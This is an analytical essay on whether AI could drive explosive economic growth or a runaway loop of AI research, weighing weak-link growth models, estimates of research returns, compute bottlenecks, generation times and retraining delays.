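Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but doubt that the weak links of the past will last. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task they can do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because that is most profitable. This seems right, and Jones says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But companies have always had this incentive, so the historical growth rate of about 2% a year already includes whatever they achieved by targeting bottlenecks.

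Coey also suggests ways AI might speed up growth that the model leaves out. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results, or choose better experiments, which would change numbers the model treats as fixed. AI agents could form a new kind of labour that, unlike the human workforce, grows as fast as companies invest in it. Where people and machines do a task together, better machines could make people more productive at the bottleneck, which the model rules out by treating the two as substitutes within each task. These gaps are plausible, but Coey does not estimate how much any of them would speed up growth, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

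Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because robots that can do general work as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will probably need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. After that, σ would matter much less because human labour would no longer be the weak link, though energy might be.

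Automating 99% of tasks by 2040 would be a very sharp break with the past. Machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 by ChatGPT's count, so they would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. That criticism of the data is fair, but the evidence for the threshold is weaker. It consists largely of benchmarks of cognitive work, including the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Bayesian Investor assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work. Whether robots are improving that fast is a separate question, about the production loop.

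Rapid progress in AI need not lead to rapid economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI's capabilities are already exploding, and they show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth if machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require several things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy, enough buyers for the extra output, and no cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.

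Much faster growth would also require people to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. If they spend the money they save on care, housing or live music instead, the automated part of the economy shrinks as a share of the total, just as computers did. Moll and Imas recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year. Growth of 30% a year for 15 years would make it about 50 times as large, which is a much stranger prediction than it seems when stated as a percentage.

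*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Jones's earlier simulations, modelling how different paths of AI capability would affect the US economy by 2030. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in the journal version of his essay, translated into Chinese in *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026). Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the modest scenario, AI does 4% of tasks and the economy is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and the economy is 8.3% larger. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of tasks, the economy is 32% larger, and unemployment is almost 12%.

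The extreme result is within the 20% to 50% range that the weak-link formula gives for a third of the economy when σ is between 0.3 and 0.5. So even with weak links, there could be several years of double-digit growth if AI takes over enough work quickly enough. But the scenarios assume particular paths of AI capability, so they can't show how likely the extreme one is. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by AI systems that recursively improve themselves, which is the point in dispute.

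Economists can also add too many bottlenecks to their models. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* warns that the more bottlenecks a modeller adds to limit growth, the more the result looks forced. Epoch's researchers now think explosive growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios than they did before. But modellers who leave out bottlenecks can be suspected of forcing the result too, and the history of computers provides at least some independent evidence that bottlenecks exist.

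### Research as the exception

Past automation also reached research, but only parts of it. Computers automated calculation, and more recently AI automated the prediction of protein structures. People still had to decide what to calculate and which hypotheses to test. Machines have never done all the research in any large field, so the 150-year record contains no example of the event that would start a research loop.

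Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't fill this gap. Coey points out that a model like this can't represent AI improving itself. Research in the model uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so laboratories automate at the same pace as farms and shops. The model also has a single stock of ideas, which doesn't separate ideas about AI from ideas about tractors. It therefore can't capture the enormous improvement in AI that could occur if AI research became fully automatic in 2030 while the rest of the economy took until 2070.

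The record is therefore much better evidence about what would follow a runaway in AI research than about whether one will happen. Even with far better software, growth might rise by only a few percentage points for years. Jones expects a larger rise in the end, and writes in the journal version of his essay that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI takes over nearly all the weak links.

Research can also have weak links, and the same formula applies to them. But the σ for tasks within AI research may differ from the σ for the economy, and a laboratory that redesigns its work around AI may be able to drop some tasks that looked essential.

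## Whether AI gains outrun the growing difficulty of research

Every improvement in AI makes the next AI researcher more capable, whether that researcher is a person with a better tool or a copy of the new model. It also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. People who expect AI self-improvement to keep accelerating and people who expect it to fade accept both effects but disagree about which is stronger.

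### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity in each field by dividing its growth rate by its number of researchers, and found it falling in almost every field they studied. For example, the research needed for each doubling of chip density has risen 18-fold, the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom.

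In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues reported that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed a little, so the growth produced per researcher had fallen 41-fold. In cancer medicine, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. Cancer research had become more productive in the decade before 1985, however, so a field's research productivity can rise before it declines.

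In the table, β is the exponent from the simple model of the research loop. It measures how quickly progress gets harder as a field advances. The last column is 1/β, the returns to research if researchers never duplicated each other's work.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
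| Corn yields (two calculations) | 1969–2009 | −6.2% and −9.9% | 4.5 and 7.2 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet the returns to chip research are far above one. Chip density doubled about every two years, so the decline was spread over more than 20 doublings, and research productivity fell by only about 13% with each one. The productivity of the whole economy takes over 40 years to double, and by the same calculation research productivity falls by about 90% per doubling. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but whether a loop could run away depends on how much harder they get with each doubling.

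The figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data and could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three years would for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Most people have other reasons to believe that research causes growth, but these data add little evidence for it.

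The estimates for software that Forethought relied on also come from Erdil and colleagues. Their best data are on Stockfish, a free chess program. They had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. From these, they estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could still be above one. For each of the other fields, they had only a single average rate of progress over between four and 21 years, so the 90% ranges are wide: 0.5 to 3.7 for trial-and-error learning, 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming and 1.3 to 6.9 for programs that solve logic problems. Only the last range lies entirely above one.

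The chess data also show a weakness in the usual shortcut for estimating returns to research effort, which is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year while testing grew by 23%, so the shortcut gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut is reliable only when progress is steady. The fitted model implies that Stockfish was improving faster than its extra testing could sustain, so its progress should have been slowing.

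### A condition with three elasticities

In the simple model of the loop, AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also applies while people still do much of it. It multiplies three elasticities:

- *r*, the returns to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- *e* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%. Better AI counts as extra effort because it lets the same laboratory get more done.
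- *c* is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

If algorithms become 1% more efficient, capabilities rise by *c*%, research effort by *e* × *c*% and, in time, efficiency by a further *r* × *e* × *c*%. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

The same condition follows from Jones's equation for research. If research effort grows in proportion to $A^{ec}$, then

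$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda ec-\beta}$$

and growth speeds up when λ*ec* is larger than β. Since *r* is λ/β, this is the condition above. The model with fully automated research is the special case in which *e* × *c* equals one, so that twice the efficiency means twice the researchers.

This partly solves a problem that has troubled the debate since Chalmers, the lack of an agreed unit of intelligence. If Epoch AI gave every model twice as many points, *c* would double, *e* would halve and their product would stay the same. Researchers can therefore tell whether algorithmic efficiency is on course for a runaway without deciding what a point of capability is worth.

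### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use a shortcut to estimate *r*, dividing one growth rate by another. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the companies' staff and chips, which makes *r* about 1. For *c* they use 6.5, the figure that links index points to training compute, and assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute.

With those two figures, *e* has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

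To see what a point has actually been worth, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. There was no conclusive evidence at that time that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so

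$$e \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \times e \times c \approx 1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5 \approx 0.56$$

At that strength, each round of the loop adds less than the one before. If an outside discovery made AI one point better, the loop would add another 0.56 points, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.3 points. AI would more than double the effect of the discovery without setting off a runaway. To reach the threshold, the engineers' productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points.

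### How far to trust 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and other plausible inputs can raise or lower the result substantially. Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | *r* × *e* × *c* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
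| Engineers' work is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The shortcut overstates returns threefold, as it did for chess | 0.19 |

The threefold figure for efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. A newer estimate that includes the later stages of training is tenfold. If that is right and the other inputs hold, the loop is already past the threshold. Kaplan's statement that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute would also raise the figure, since a model that reached the same score with less compute must have had better methods. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, because the companies now spend much more on running AI for their own researchers, and that would lower the returns.

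Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to better AI. The fourfold gain is what engineers said about themselves, and it is probably too high. It also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, rather than with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code that each engineer contributes per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even if it were the true gain over the same 16 points, the product would be 0.84. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the eightfold rise implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. (METR is the research organisation where Cunningham works.)

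Research as a whole gains less than the engineers do, because it also requires computing power. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is also their share of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total research output by only about 1.6.

The 6.5 is the best measured of the three inputs, but it relies on the assumption that algorithms and compute are interchangeable, which is wrong if some methods help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason for hope. Companies may have found such methods because they were scaling up, and researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

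The calibration is too weak to show which side of the threshold the industry is on. It is more useful for showing how large an effect AI would need to have on research to cross the threshold. That effect is larger than the one most of the evidence suggests so far.

### Why the loop may be getting stronger

The 9% is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earliest. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI research, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped a good deal. If the first eight of the 16 points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight must have multiplied their productivity by another 3.3 for the total gain to be fourfold. Each recent point would then have raised productivity by about 16%, and the product would already be 0.98.

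The companies' budgets offer another way to estimate *e*. If a company spends its money well, an extra dollar brings the same gain whichever input it buys, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI shows how much that AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by the value of a better model. Estimates based on work from 2023 imply that a model one point better is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. To get a 15% rise in total research effort from each point, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI, and under the lower estimate even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

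No company publishes that share, but it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The computing share must have started below 1%, but OpenAI would be unlikely to have increased it so much if the AI were not useful. According to Salvaggio's summary, METR's November assessment of Anthropic also attributes most of a recent speed-up in the company's progress to AI.

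### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The condition that the product exceed one covers only the narrow capabilities that feed back into AI research, so meeting it would not mean that AI's progress was accelerating in everything. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and on whether that amount is shrinking.

For example, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency might rise by 7% with every doubling of efficiency, while the benefit to broad capabilities from a given percentage gain fell by 13%. Multiplying 1.07 by 0.87 gives 0.93, so broad capabilities would grow 7% more slowly after each doubling even though AI research kept speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other work that computers can check, and slow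 progress in messier fields. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to go on learning while people use them, and progress would then quickly broaden.

AI may also be good at only some parts of AI research, in which case progress could speed up and then stall. For example, if half the cost of a $100 million training run goes to steps that AI can't improve, the run will still cost at least $50 million, however much cheaper AI makes the other steps.

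| Times AI halves the cost of its steps | Total cost | Overall gain in efficiency | Share of cost AI can still reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | – | 50% |
| 1 | $75 million | 1.33 times | 33% |
| 2 | $62.5 million | 1.6 times | 20% |
| 3 | $56.3 million | 1.78 times | 11% |
| Without limit | $50 million | 2 times | 0% |

If the better AI found each halving faster than the last, the early rounds would look like the start of a runaway, but the gain could never exceed twofold because AI would be speeding up only half of the work. Progress would pick up again only if AI began to help with the other half. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can at most double its speed.

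METR has found some evidence of such stalling in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors' improvements cost about $2,500 for every 1% gain in speed. AI agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents quickly take all the fruit they can reach. The result comes from a single run on a small model, and a more capable agent might find further improvements. Still, a million copies of a model would be of little use if they all ran out of ideas at the same point.

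### Another version of the threshold

The condition can also take the form of a single number, like the *k* of Fermi's reactor. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training and ends up in the next model, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder. Gains grow from one round to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below. Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to the one in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The two are identical if one measures capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, because χ*a* then equals λ*ec* and σ equals β.

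The threshold is therefore mathematically sound, but it isn't independent evidence, and Burtsev has no measurements to put into it. The paper's simulations use illustrative values, but they show how much feedback can matter even when it stays below the threshold. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 24 years to reach the level representing AGI and 96 years to reach the one representing superintelligence. Weak feedback, always below the threshold, shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback Burtsev tried, superintelligence follows AGI in about five months, after which progress slows because the simulated field is running out of improvements.

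Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. If each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.56 from its own work and gains another 0.25 from each of its two rivals, the number for the group is 1.06. A measurement inside one company could miss the feedback that passes between companies through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues may capture some of this feedback, because their estimate of algorithmic progress covers the whole field and so includes what companies learn from each other.

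### The missing data

AI companies already have much of the information that would settle whether AI gains outrun the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of requests for such information, and chose ones that companies could feasibly answer in public.

| What researchers need to know | What they have now | What companies could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | The training compute of every model since 2024 |
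| Growth in research effort | Total staff numbers and rough estimates of computing power | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments, data and running AI |
| Response of research effort to better AI | Surveys and counts of code | Trials that measure what extra capability adds to research |
| Response of capabilities to efficiency | The link between index scores and training compute | Efficiency gains measured in both small and large training runs |

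They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces, and would like detailed interviews with staff about what it still does badly.

The trials would fill the largest gap. A company could randomly assign research teams to one of two models that are five points apart on the index, and compare how much the teams achieve. If the returns to research are about 1, the teams with the better model would have to achieve about 2.2 times as much to meet the threshold. If each point raises achievement by 9%, they would achieve about 1.5 times as much. A well-run trial could detect that difference, though it is hard to judge how much a research team has achieved, and the projects would have to run long enough to produce real results.

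The company would also have to publish its training compute and research spending, because if the returns were 1.8, a gain of 1.5 times would be enough for a runaway. And it would need to repeat the trial with each generation of models, since newer ones may help research more.

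## Whether computing power and training time limit the speed of the loop

A company that had automated AI research could run millions of AI researchers and still lack enough chips to test their ideas and enough time to train the next model. The simple model of the loop largely leaves out both limits, because in it chips only set the pace and a better method makes the AI researchers more productive as soon as someone finds it.

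### Thinking in place of experiments

Extra thinking can reduce the computing power that research needs. Researchers who think longer can design better experiments, drop weak ideas before testing them, or learn from small runs what they would otherwise learn from large ones. If this works well enough, thinking and computing power are substitutes. If every good idea still has to go through a large test run, they are complements, because more ideas are then of little use without more chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, as it does for tasks in the economy. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

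The table shows the factor by which total research effort rises as the company adds AI researchers, assuming that thinking and computing power start out equally important and that the number of chips for experiments stays fixed.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
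| 1 million times | just under 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how σ determines the condition for a runaway. If σ is above one, the condition is the same as in the simple model: λ, which allows for duplicated work, must be larger than β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If σ is below one, the loop can run away only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off a runaway without AI.

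If σ is exactly one, the answer depends on how much of research effort is thinking. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the simple model gives a runaway because λ is larger than β. But if thinking makes up only a third of research effort, the effective λ falls to 0.2, well below β, and there is no runaway.

### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies split their spending between staff and chips. Their data has 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

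The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, is 2.58. This means that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop a runaway.

Their other version accounts for experiments growing along with the models. A test that was large enough to be informative for a 2018 model may be of little use for a 2024 model. They therefore count how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, rather than its raw computing power. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. σ can't meaningfully be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

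The two versions disagree because the baseline uses the price of a unit of computing power, while the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Suppose the price of a unit halves while the leading model comes to need ten times as many units. Computing power has become cheaper, but a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on chips. In the baseline version, they were shifting money towards an input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if the inputs were substitutes. In the other version, that input had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

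The data are not enough to tell which version is right. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. That favours the version with full-size experiments, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption kept the number of full-size experiments a company could run constant, although that number is the quantity this version is based on. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

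An error in the ratio matters only if the ratio is off by a different factor in different years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports research which found that most research and development computing goes to internal research and producing data, not final training runs. That finding is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of one third, at least for recent years.

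The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the data and method used. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards is included. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold. The estimates for full-size experiments stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but every check kept the doubtful assumption that research computing rises and falls in step with training.

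Some forecasters assume an answer to this question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out runaway progress through software improvements alone.

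AI might loosen this limit by learning more from small experiments than people can. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. Companies already benefit from small runs in this way and still face the limit, but an advantage that grew as AI improved would remove it. How far the advantage could grow depends on whether small runs contain the information needed to predict full-size ones.

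### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small training runs have been a poor guide to some of the most important inventions. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to predict text equally well.

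Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the team measured only 7.9 times when it tested the improvements together. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, such as better training data, the total for small models came to about 76 times, less than 1% of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models get bigger. The larger one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend holds up to the training budgets of 2023, the gap there is about 350 times. The other change, a better rule for dividing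 a budget between a larger model and more data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Measured in doublings, the two changes make up 88% of all the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

This matters for the loop because an old invention can look like continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word and are roughly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. If a company trained a larger one every year and invented nothing, the models' efficiency would stay the same relative to ordinary Transformers but rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, purely because the company bought more chips. Estimates of the returns to research may credit researchers with some of this growth, which would disappear in a runaway on a fixed number of chips.

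The figures for 2023 are extrapolated from models with only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, so modest errors in the trend would change them considerably. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. Ho and colleagues had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But they used the published results of past models, in which new methods and bigger budgets arrived together, making their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could separate them, but only in small models. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

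Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies found such methods because they were scaling up. If so, the record can't show what researchers would have found with a fixed supply of chips. A fixed supply also wouldn't be small. A company that stopped buying chips today could keep using every method that needs a very large training run, and would lose only the extra benefit of even larger runs.

But the reply doesn't address the problem of discovery. If the next architecture as important as the Transformer looks unremarkable in small tests, or even worse than what it replaces, somebody has to pay for a large test to find out how good it is. A million AI researchers would then be waiting for the same few large runs.

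### Why an infinity needs ever shorter generations

Even with unlimited chips, each cycle of the loop takes time. Ord calls this time the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

Without generations, the condition is fairly simple. Let $f(A)$ be the speed at which AI improves when its ability is $A$. A small gain $dA$ then takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity gives

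$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this sum is finite, ability becomes infinite at the date $t^*$. If $f(A)$ is $A^2$ and ability starts at 1, the sum is 1. If $f(A)$ is $A$, the sum is infinite and ability grows exponentially.

The rule $A \log A$ lies between these cases, with growth that speeds up forever but stays finite. Ability is squared at regular intervals, rising from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, because they learned from one another. He admits that this would happen only in a narrow range of cases, and that a little duplicated work or growing difficulty would be enough to prevent it.

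The range becomes much wider once improvement comes in steps. Ord compares the loop with a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. These steps are too short to notice, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough, but a step in AI research can take months.

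Suppose each new generation takes six months, and its ability equals the previous generation's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after two and a half years. It remains finite after any number of generations. If ability instead grew continuously by the same rule, it would reach infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

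If each generation takes six months, ten generations take five years, however large the gains are. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, they take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fit within 12 months.

| Length of each generation | Ten generations | A hundred generations | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | never |
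| 6 months, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 18 months | 31 months | never |
| 6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 39 months | almost 60 months | 60 months |
| 6 months, then half as long each time | almost 12 months | almost 12 months | 12 months |
| Half as long each time, but never under 1 month | 17.5 months | 9 years | never |

Ability reaches infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Ord proves that these two conditions are also sufficient. If the length of each generation shrinks towards zero too slowly, as in the second row, ability can't reach infinity at a finite date, even if it multiplies by a larger factor every time. If the length shrinks fast enough, the gains can be tiny and can even get smaller, from 1 to a half to a third and so on, because those fractions still add up without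 limit.

Generation times are unlikely to fall to zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would soon run out of ways to improve if the underlying model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore expects there to be a minimum generation time. If each generation improved on the last by a constant percentage, progress would accelerate while generations were getting shorter, then continue at a steady exponential rate until it reached some other limit.

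A minimum time for each generation is a strong objection to literally infinite progress, which hardly anyone expected, but a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion. If each generation took a month and was 50% better than the last, AI would improve about 130-fold every year. Progress could also keep accelerating after generations reached their minimum length if the gains from one generation to the next kept growing.

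Ord's result also means that evidence from a few years can neither confirm nor exclude growth to infinity unless one assumes a particular curve, because the outcome depends on all future generations. AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on for ever without reaching infinity, though many people would conclude from the first few months that it was heading there. Doubling times can also mislead, because they shrink towards zero if the gains grow fast enough, even when every generation takes six months. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times directly.

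### Retraining from scratch

Training time is the most obvious limit on the loop's speed. A leading model took about three months to train in early 2025, and AI systems that invent a better training method get no smarter until somebody uses it to train their successors. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how much this would slow runaway improvement.

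Davidson roughly estimates that, without retraining, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before its progress became twice as fast. With retraining, an AI company also has to halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing power, in half the time, instead of training a better model. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. It still accelerates, but each doubling of its speed takes about 20% longer.

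The delay from retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If progress would become twice as fast after one doubling without retraining, it takes two doublings with retraining. The argument also requires that companies can keep spreading a training run over more chips working in parallel. If some part of training has to happen in sequence, a run has a minimum length, and by Ord's argument progress would no longer reach infinity.

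Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all research, before companies could shorten their training runs. The table shows how many months pass before the simulated software reaches infinity. In practice, software would run into some limit instead.

| Doublings before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
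|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, far more than a 20% increase. The two results differ mainly because they start from different points. If automation arrives gradually, companies can shorten their training runs along the way, so training is already fast by the time AI does all the research. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months at that point, and much more plausible if they take one month or less.

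The version of the simulation with retraining spends half its chips on training and the version without spends none, so part of the slowdown may come from having fewer chips for research and not from waiting. However, the simulated company keeps training the same model and never starts again from scratch, which slows the loop less than the paper's title suggests. Davidson also leaves out ways companies can improve a model without a new pretraining run, such as better tools, fine-tuning or more efficient ways of running it, which would make a fast explosion easier.

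### What a six-week delay would change

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, added the delay to its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this postponed dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

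If every generation had to wait for the previous one to finish pretraining, a six-week delay would push back everything after it by six weeks. The estimated two to three days is about 6% of that, which implies that pretraining rarely holds up the rest of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the run can use whatever they have found by the time it starts in January.

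Some evidence suggests that progress can continue while a large training run is delayed. OpenAI's o1 model far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so large gains can come from stages other than pretraining. And if most research computing goes into data and experiments, as Transformer reports, delaying one final run doesn't affect most of the work. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this view, because if some methods show their benefits only in very large runs, delaying such a run also delays learning which methods those are.

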